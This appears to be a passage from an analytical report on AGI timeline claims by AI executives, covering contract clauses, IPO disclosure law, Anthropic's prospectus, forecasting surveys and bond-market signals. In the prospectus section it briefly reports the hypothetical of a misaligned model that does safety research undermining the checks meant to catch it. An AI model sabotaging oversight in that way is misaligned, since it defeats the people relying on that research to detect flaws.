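| July 2019 | No public test, though OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economically valuable work | OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to confidential research methods if AGI came before 2030 |
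| April 2026 | No test | Nothing in the announced terms |

Because Microsoft would lose rights once OpenAI declared AGI, the clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to object. The 2023 definition, which The Information revealed in December 2024, made an early declaration much harder. It depended on earnings, so a system could have outperformed most workers without counting as AGI, while a very profitable chatbot might have counted without being especially intelligent. The panel introduced in 2025 moved the question back towards what AI can do and took the final decision away from both companies.

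On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced the current terms of its agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and no longer shares its own revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. If they are right, Altman could declare AGI without changing what OpenAI owes Microsoft.

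An early report made Amazon's investment in OpenAI look like a new deal of this kind, but the terms Amazon later disclosed do not use the word AGI. On 25 February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and a further $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or went public. The companies were still negotiating then and signed two days later. Under the terms described in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon had to buy the remaining $35 billion in shares as soon as OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon could also buy them earlier, and the commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

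In the public filing of the contract, OpenAI's *Equity Commitment* (2026), asterisks replace the passages that would identify the milestones, with a note that the missing information is "not material". In securities law, information is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, here an Amazon shareholder. The $35 billion is little more than 1% of Amazon's market value, so the "not material" label does not imply that the milestones were trivial.

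The milestone could have been AGI, although GeekWire took a remark by Altman as a sign that it was not. On the day of the announcement, he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." He ruled out only deals like Microsoft's, in which reaching AGI would have ended some of the company's rights. Under the reported Amazon terms, reaching AGI would instead have triggered a payment.

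OpenAI no longer has anything to gain under its deal with Amazon by announcing AGI, because Amazon has now paid in full. Amazon invested $13.7 billion more in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it had paid. Amazon was free to invest early, so the payments are not evidence that OpenAI had met a milestone, let alone reached AGI.

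### How US law treats forecasts to investors

Before first selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1, which consists mainly of the prospectus for investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood, or left out a material fact that the law required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care.

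An interview is less risky because an investor who sues for fraud over a chief executive's podcast remark generally has to show that the executive knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies further protection for forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts and product plans. An investor's claim over such a statement fails if the company gave meaningful warnings alongside it, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Congress excluded IPOs from this protection. The usual justification is that a company selling shares for the first time has little public record against which buyers can check its forecasts. In an IPO case, courts can still consider whether the prospectus contained enough warnings to keep a forecast from misleading anyone.

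SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public on 12 June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, so Musk's later forecasts came from the head of a listed company. If SpaceX's shareholders sued over his August post forecasting superhuman AI by the end of 2027, they would probably have to prove that he knew the forecast was false. If the same forecast had been in SpaceX's prospectus, people who bought shares in the IPO could have sued without proving that. Musk therefore takes less legal risk by forecasting AGI on X than SpaceX would have taken by doing so in its prospectus.

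Opinions get some protection even in a prospectus. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, if the opinion contained a false fact, or if the company left out facts about its basis that made it misleading. A company that wrote "We believe powerful AI will arrive by 2028" would therefore risk liability if most of its own researchers had told it otherwise.

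Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over "puffery", meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A claim that AI will change the world would probably count as puffery, but a claim that it will write 90% of code within six months might be too specific. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to remove dates and percentages from a prospectus while leaving in general optimism.

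Companies also have good reason to add warnings, because shareholders sue over hidden dangers and seldom if ever over too many warnings. Courts have allowed claims against companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened, which encourages companies to mention real incidents. A long list of frightening risks is therefore weak evidence that a company's leaders fear them.

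### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of a share sale planned for November. Risks take up 93 of the document's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. Still, an earlier draft had about 80 pages on risks and only 48 describing Anthropic's business.

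Anthropic's finances are stronger than its headline loss suggests. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accountants record that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion.

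Anthropic's spending commitments are a much bigger gamble. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, citing Reuters, puts them at a minimum of $518 billion over ten years and reports that Anthropic must pay about 80% of this even if it does not use the computing power. Kahawatungu counts about $637 billion in named contracts, and Mowshowitz gives a total of roughly $800 billion. The totals probably differ partly because some contracts set a minimum and others a maximum. For example, Anthropic will pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion by 2029.

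Even the lowest total averages $52 billion a year, and Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September was $35 billion. If revenue continued at its third-quarter pace, it would reach about $67 billion a year, enough to cover the lowest total and leave about $15 billion for salaries and everything else. The higher totals would require further growth. Anthropic has in effect bet that AI will become much more valuable within a few years, and it needs investors who expect the same.

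The SpaceX contract also complicates the idea of a race, because Musk's company is renting computing capacity to Anthropic while competing with it to build AGI. Anthropic expected all of the capacity to be available in December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month, which is more than half of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

Anthropic presents falling behind its rivals as a serious danger. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He concludes that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The warning to investors is a simpler, commercial version of the race argument. It does not depend on the rival being careless or hostile, because Anthropic's shareholders lose money whichever rival wins.

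Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic warns that the same plan could go badly wrong. Models that build other models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reports, and new models could arrive too quickly for the company to test and safeguard them. Claude also does some of Anthropic's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it, as Nolan notes. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up. Investors will have little say in how Anthropic handles these risks, because its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote.

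Anthropic also acknowledges that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz, by contrast, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. Nolan is comparing the disclosures with those in an ordinary prospectus, while Mowshowitz is comparing them with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere.

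| Subject | Anthropic's leaders in speech and essays | Anthropic in its prospectus | Prospectus wording reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that builds its successor | Clark: more than 60% likely by the end of 2028 | Models could substantially automate AI development in the near future | IBTimes UK |
| Speed of change | Amodei: powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two | AI will quickly transform every sector of the world economy | 24 Chasa |
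| Extinction | Amodei: a 10 to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | IBTimes UK |
| Jobs | Amodei in May 2026: AI will make people more productive rather than replace them | Economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than from earlier technologies | Hindustan Times |

In the first three rows, general statements have replaced the leaders' dates and probabilities. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, but Anthropic can be just as vague when it is not selling shares. A timeline in its public essay *When AI builds itself* gives the date for closing the loop as "20XX?". Clark was giving his own estimate, while a document in the company's name has to suit colleagues who may disagree with him. On jobs, the prospectus is more worrying than Amodei's recent remarks. Legal caution can also explain that, since a company preparing an IPO runs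 a risk if it promises too much or leaves out a danger.

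## How can belief be told apart from salesmanship?

Because leaders have an incentive to say that AGI is near, one who privately thought it was far off might still say it was near. This makes such statements less informative, though they may still be true and sincere.

### How much cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it at the time. A podcast forecast about 2029 comes close, whereas a company can be taken to court over its prospectus. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much cheap talk can convey when speaker and listener want different things.

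The simplest version of their model applies to AGI. Nearness runs from 0 (very distant) to 1 (imminent), and an investor considers every value equally likely. The leader knows the true value. The investor wants to act on that value, but the leader wants the investor to act as if it were higher by an amount *b*. Exact figures are useless because the leader would inflate any figure the investor was willing to believe.

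A vaguer message can still give the investor some information. If *b* is 0.1, the leader can credibly convey only whether the value is below or above 0.3. An investor who hears "far" acts on 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "near" acts on 0.65, the middle of the upper range. A leader who knows the value is exactly 0.3 wants the investor to act on 0.4. That is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so the leader has no reason to prefer either word. The leader does better by saying "far" at any lower value and "near" at any higher one. "Near" then covers 70% of the possibilities, so the investor learns less from it than from "far". In general, the cut-off is ½ − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches ¼, the leader always says "near" and the investor learns nothing.

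### What a biased forecast is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a leader's claim that AGI is near should change a listener's estimate. Suppose the listener starts with a 30% chance that AGI is near, and that the leader says it is near 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it is not. In 1,000 such cases, AGI is near in 300, and the leader says so in 285 of them. The leader also says so in 560 of the other 700. AGI is therefore near in 285 of the 845 cases in which the leader says so, and the claim should raise the listener's estimate from 30% to about 34%.

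| What the listener hears | How often, if AGI is near | How often, if it is not | Chance that AGI is near, after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader says "near" | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Speaker with no stake says "near" | 95% | 30% | 58% |
| Leader says "far" | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Speaker with no stake says "far" | 5% | 70% | 3% |

A company leader's self-interested claim that AGI is near is weak evidence, but it still slightly raises the probability that AGI is near. Someone who hears the claim and concludes that AGI is further off than they had thought is making a mistake.

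Hearing the leader say "far" moves the listener about five times as much as hearing "near", so statements against interest deserve attention. They are stronger evidence when the speaker would rarely make them if they were false. If the leader would say "far" only 1% of the time when AGI was near, instead of 5%, hearing it would cut the chance that AGI is near to 2%. The listener also has to know the speaker's interest. Altman's softer line on office jobs in May 2026 suited a company about to file for an IPO, though it looks like a statement against interest.

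The percentages in the example are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones directly. A listener can get some idea of them by asking whether people without a stake agree with the leaders, whether leaders with similar interests agree with each other, whether the leaders said the same thing before they stood to gain from saying it, and whether they act on it even when that hurts their interests.

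### Do people without a stake agree?

Most outsiders expect AGI later than the leaders do. The largest recent survey is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* by AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the survey's dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). A two-year scorecard headed *Situational Awareness* gives figures from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small survey by the news site Cybernews.

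| Who answered, and when | How many | What has to arrive | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: authors at leading AI venues, December 2024 | 1,580 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts: same survey | Not given separately | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts, April and May 2026 | At least 264, including superforecasters | AI beats a top-10% professional at 90% of the desk work in every such job, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
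| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | Included above | Same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | About 2,000 | The first general AI system | 50% chance by 2033 |
| Cybernews: researchers, October 2026 | 103 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 22% say it exists, 24% within two years, 19% in three to five |

Only the Cybernews respondents gave dates close to the leaders', but there were few of them and their question used a loose definition of AGI. The other groups' forecasts have been getting closer to the leaders', though. AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in its 2016 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey. The Metaculus median fell from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

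Answers depend so much on wording that these surveys can hardly be used to refute anyone. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, yet AI Impacts' respondents put the automation of every occupation 56 years later than the automation of every task, and the survey's organisers don't know why. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports a gap of 69 years in the 2023 round. Wording affects expert forecasters too. Hadshar reports that in a 2022 tournament superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In a questionnaire afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance that cheap AI able to fully replace human labour would exist by 2070, even though that deadline was twenty years later.

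The expert panel's date of 2050 also makes AGI look closer than the experts expect, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%, and the even-odds date falls in the late 2050s. Respondents were also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so they had to predict one another's opinions. A similar question had already caused confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The figure was actually the share of panel members whom respondents expected to choose that scenario, and the institute corrected the error.

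Survey results also depend on who answers. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and staff at frontier companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals from which it drew its sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to a bias in the other direction, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

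Sceptics often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) puts the number of respondents at 475. The survey result contradicts Amodei's reliance on scaling laws more directly than any predicted date does. But it is still an opinion about method, and a researcher who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough might expect one soon. Just over half of the Cybernews respondents thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary.

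Having no stake has not made outsiders more accurate than company leaders. In spring 2026 the institute's median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders expected slightly too much. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI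 by 2030, made median forecasts for AI research benchmarks that were mostly right. These are all short-term results on measurable tasks, so they don't prove that outsiders are wrong about AGI, but they do make a late AGI date from a survey weak evidence against a company leader's earlier one.

Outsiders' views are also not fully independent of the leaders' views. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts on the institute's panel who gave high forecasts for AI in science often cited a statement by Hassabis. Treating Hassabis and those experts as separate sources therefore partly counts his view twice.

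### People who walked away

Former insiders have seen how the companies work and have less reason to promote them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back such shares. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, put even odds on AI becoming good enough at research before 2029 for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers. In November he and his colleagues shortened their timelines sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably reach this research milestone in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

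Kokotajlo has no product to sell, yet his timeline is shorter than Hassabis's and about the same as Amodei's. His reputation is tied to *AI 2027*, but he lengthened his timeline before shortening it in 2026, and someone interested only in defending the scenario would have had little reason to lengthen it.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports his estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade. This implies he thinks AI powerful enough to do so might arrive by then, though it isn't a date for AGI.

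Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI's staff in 2021 but now sits on its board, is a less clear case. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he said in November, speaking for himself, that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone or something overthrowing the government. He also called for a pause. OpenAI has no obvious commercial reason to want a board member to say this, so it is stronger evidence of belief than a prediction of a marvellous new product would be.

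These warnings rely heavily on one piece of evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Kokotajlo's group named METR's report as the biggest single reason for its new dates. Anthropic had removed the most important data from the published version, saying it could help competitors, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. The people giving these warnings also form a small circle. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and voiced similar fears, is married to Christiano. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are overreacting and puts the chance of the research milestone at under 50% for 2027. He also wonders why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace.

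### Do leaders with similar interests agree?

If five leaders each behaved like the one in the example and spoke independently, hearing all five say "near" would raise the listener's estimate from 30% to about 50%. Real leaders share incentives and evidence, so their agreement should raise it by less, and disagreement among them is more informative.

The heads of the largest technology firms mostly played down talk of dangerous, imminent AI, though they should have joined in early if such talk were simply good for business. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a journalist who covers AI, compiled their statements up to late 2024. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Among the heads of those firms, only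 Musk said explicitly that AI might end humanity.

Zuckerberg thought Musk's warnings about AI were bad for business. According to a book by the reporter Cade Metz, he tried in 2014 to persuade Musk to tone them down, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by pushing into AI.

Most of these statements are about how dangerous AI is, not when AGI will arrive, and the two kinds of claim differ in marketing value. Huang's current position, that AGI is here and there is little to fear, is ideal for a company selling chips, while Amodei's, that powerful AI is near and might destroy humanity, is harder to market. Nadella's remark was not against his interest either, given the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. The silence of the big firms is therefore good evidence against the theory that companies invented extinction risk as marketing,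 but weaker evidence about whether stated timelines are sincere.

### Did they say it before there was money in it?

Some AI company leaders made similar forecasts before the funding boom of the 2020s. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, centred on 2028. DeepMind was then a small start-up, and Google did not buy it until 2014. His forecast has stayed much the same since, which is hard to explain as a response to the funding market of the 2020s.

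Altman wrote in February 2015, months before starting OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He gave no date, and the company would recruit people who shared the worry. One reader of The Obsolete Newsletter's article argued that Altman's record is consistent with using the danger to win support and dropping it once safety got in the way of profit. The article's author guesses that Altman believed his warning in 2015, because Bostrom's influential book on superintelligence had come out the year before.

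Altman's later statements do track his company's interests. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and an essay he wrote in 2024 on AI's future did not mention extinction. The change could reflect pressure from investors and lawyers, or chatbots turning out to be fairly obedient. Either way, his statements became less alarming as OpenAI had more to lose, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts.

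### Do they act on it at a cost?

Spending is the most visible sign of belief, but it is ambiguous. A leader who expected strong demand for coding tools but no AGI might have signed many of Anthropic's contracts for computing power. Hassabis's decision to give up the daily management of Google DeepMind because AGI was close is stronger evidence of belief, since an executive who only wanted attention could have kept the job.

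A company also takes a risk when it lets outsiders check a claim, so doing this is better evidence of belief than talk alone. Anthropic did this when it let in METR's researchers, then partly undid it by removing the data. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions but, where a salesman would have preferred to give a number, said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

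Colleagues' testimony also points towards sincerity. An employee of a leading AI company, who had talked privately with nearly everyone relevant, told The Obsolete Newsletter that founders' worry about extinction was usually "quite a genuine concern". Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon was attacking the companies, so he had no reason to flatter them, but he may have assumed that others shared his own beliefs.

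### How sincere people can be wrong together

A sincere belief can still be unreliable. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join companies trying to build it. Suppose that in 2015 one AI researcher in ten expected AGI by 2030, and that these researchers were nine times as likely as others to join an AGI company. Half of the company's researchers would then expect AGI by 2030, even if nobody had lied or seen new evidence. The effect is probably stronger among founders, since someone who expected AGI in 2080 would have been unlikely to start Anthropic.

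Selection can also favour the well informed. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI because they see models before anyone else. The selection effect also does not show up everywhere. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first three surveys, in 2025, industry staff gave much the same forecasts as economists, computer scientists and policy researchers. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for the leading AI companies, and none of these results separates out the chief executives.

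Motivated reasoning can affect people after they join a company. They look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence, usually without noticing. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the same documents from a real lawsuit and assigned them to one side or the other. People on the plaintiff's side predicted a much larger award from the judge than people on the defendant's side, even though accurate predictions earned them money. The gap was much smaller when people learned which side they were on only after reading the documents. AI executives have known their side for years, so their position is closer to that of the participants who knew theirs before reading.

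Motivated reasoning can favour late dates too. A researcher whose skills AI may replace, or a critic who has built a reputation on doubting AI, has reasons to find flaws in evidence of progress. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made an aggressive forecast about AI in mathematics, which Todd recalls Marcus calling "pure fantasy". Schmidt proved to be one of the few people who foresaw what happened.

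### The sceptical case and the reply

A sceptic can doubt leaders' claims that AGI is near without accusing anyone of lying. Marcus argues in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that leaders would make these claims whatever the evidence, and that outlandish claims are practically part of the job. He adds that none of the executives who announced the singularity, the supposed point at which AI advances beyond human control or understanding, defined it. *AGI Hype* suggests a political motive, because if governments write rules for AGI and it never arrives, companies can sell ordinary AI with few rules on copyright, transparency or concentrated power.

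The sceptic can then argue that the outsiders who agree with the leaders are not independent of them. Panel experts quote Hassabis, Kokotajlo's group relies on METR, and METR relied on Anthropic. Setting these outsiders aside leaves mainly large surveys of researchers, most of whom expect AGI in the 2040s or later. On this view, a leader's forecast is no evidence of when AGI will arrive.

The political motive fits the record poorly. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, though a company may welcome talk about AGI and still oppose binding rules on it. The panel experts are evidence against the echo theory, because they heard the leaders' forecasts, still expected slower progress, and underestimated how fast it would be.

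Even if the sceptic is right that the forecasts are worthless, ignoring them only returns the listener in the example to 30%. Moving the estimate further takes evidence that doesn't depend on a leader's word. Some of that evidence favours short timelines, such as METR's measurements of task length and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Other evidence doesn't, such as Marcus's count in 2026 that AI could still do no more than two of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

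## Do short timelines and race talk raise investment?

Talk of near AGI and of a race to build it probably raises investment in AI, but nobody has measured by how much. Such talk seems to matter most for start-ups with little to sell, and for how far ahead of demand the largest firms are willing to build. Much of the other investment depends on revenue.

### The size of the build-out

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and their chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how their forecasts for the year rose.

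| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

In the third quarter these four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. 凤凰网's *32万亿美元真相* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than $850 billion for the year across a wider group of six cloud companies. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend about $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

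The spending is using up the companies' cash. Over the twelve months to September, the four had $62 billion left after investment, down from $209 billion a year before. Technology companies have borrowed to fill the gap, issuing $296 billion of investment-grade bonds by mid-October.

Estimates of how much of the US stock market depends on AI vary with the definition. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies, including power utilities, and found that in October they made up almost 49% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* put the share of the market at roughly 40% in July. These figures overstate the market's dependence on AI because they include companies like Amazon, which would still have a huge online retail business without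 it.

### The case against spending too little

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that for Google the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, and that it could find other uses for any surplus capacity. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars and that this would be very unfortunate, but he thought it riskier to build on the assumption that superintelligence was five years away and then find that it was possible in three.

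Like Anthropic's warning to investors about falling behind its rivals, this is the race argument in financial form.

The newsvendor model, a textbook rule for stocking goods, shows how race talk can raise spending even if nobody's date for AGI changes. A newspaper seller has to order copies before knowing how many people will want one. If each missing copy costs the seller *U* and each unsold copy costs *O*, the best order covers demand in a fraction *U*/(*U* + *O*) of the possible cases. A company that loses four times as much from a missing unit of computing capacity as from a surplus one should build enough for 80% of the futures it considers possible. If it comes to fear that a shortage would give a rival a permanent lead, the ratio might rise to 19 to 1, and the company should then build enough for 95%.

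A company that follows this rule will usually end up with too much capacity. If several competitors follow it, each preparing to win the same customers, the industry will overbuild by even more. Pichai's point about other uses is also weaker than it sounds, because most of the equipment does not last long. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment. These generally have a useful life of six years, so a server that sits idle for two years loses a third of its useful life.

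Amazon's management gave investors a different reason in October 2026. It called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the world did not work that way. It expected Amazon's cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who counts how often companies mention superintelligence when they report results, found no mentions at Amazon or Alphabet, which together account for more than half of the four companies' planned spending. Customer demand may really be their main reason for spending. But companies have legal reasons to keep AGI dates out of what they tell shareholders. And Hassabis, Alphabet's chief scientist since August 2026, said in October that he expected AGI in two to three years.

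### Do bond investors believe in near AGI?

If investors as a whole believed the shortest timelines, interest rates should be much higher. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) consider AI that either pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or kills everyone. People who expected to be far richer or dead in ten years would have little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract money. Share prices are a poorer gauge, because faster growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

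In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate is *r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*, where *ρ* measures people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of death, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *δ* is zero and *γ* is 1, the real rate rises from 3% to 31% when growth rises from 2% to 30%.

Actual rates are far below that. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal historical range. When Chow and colleagues first set out the argument, they said low rates meant either that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong.

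The test cannot detect modest beliefs, though. Suppose investors think there is a probability *p* that, before a 30-year bond matures, AI will either kill them or make them so rich that the repayment is worth almost nothing to them. The bond's price should then fall by a fraction *p*, which raises its yearly return by about −ln(1 − *p*)/30. A 10% chance adds only 0.35 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of inflation and central-bank policy. A 50% chance adds 2.3 points, and a 90% chance, which is what Amodei gives for powerful AI within ten years, adds 7.7. If the theory is right, many investors may take transformative AI seriously, but few can both share Amodei's confidence and expect AI to transform the economy this much.

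Most of the money in the build-out therefore probably comes from people who expect something less dramatic. Halperin suggests they expect a boom like that of the late 1990s, in which AI companies earn a lot without the economy growing at 30%. A confident minority can still direct large sums. He says people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars because they believe another industrial revolution is close.

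### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

Investors seem to learn something from new models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields on long-term US government bonds (the yearly return to someone who buys at the current price) fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. They stayed lower for about six weeks.

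To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, changes as large as the real ones appeared about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With a 30-day window, they appeared 13% of the time, too often to rule out chance.

They then divided the releases by how the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, changed around each one. The date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that suggested faster progress. The pattern largely held when they dropped any one release or controlled for other economic news.

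The fall in yields is puzzling because, under Chow and colleagues' theory, good news about AI should raise them. Taken literally, a standard model implies that an average release cut expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Other economists offer less strange explanations. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay co-written by Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that faster growth would raise US tax revenue much more than it would raise government spending, making government debt safer and so more valuable. It estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt.

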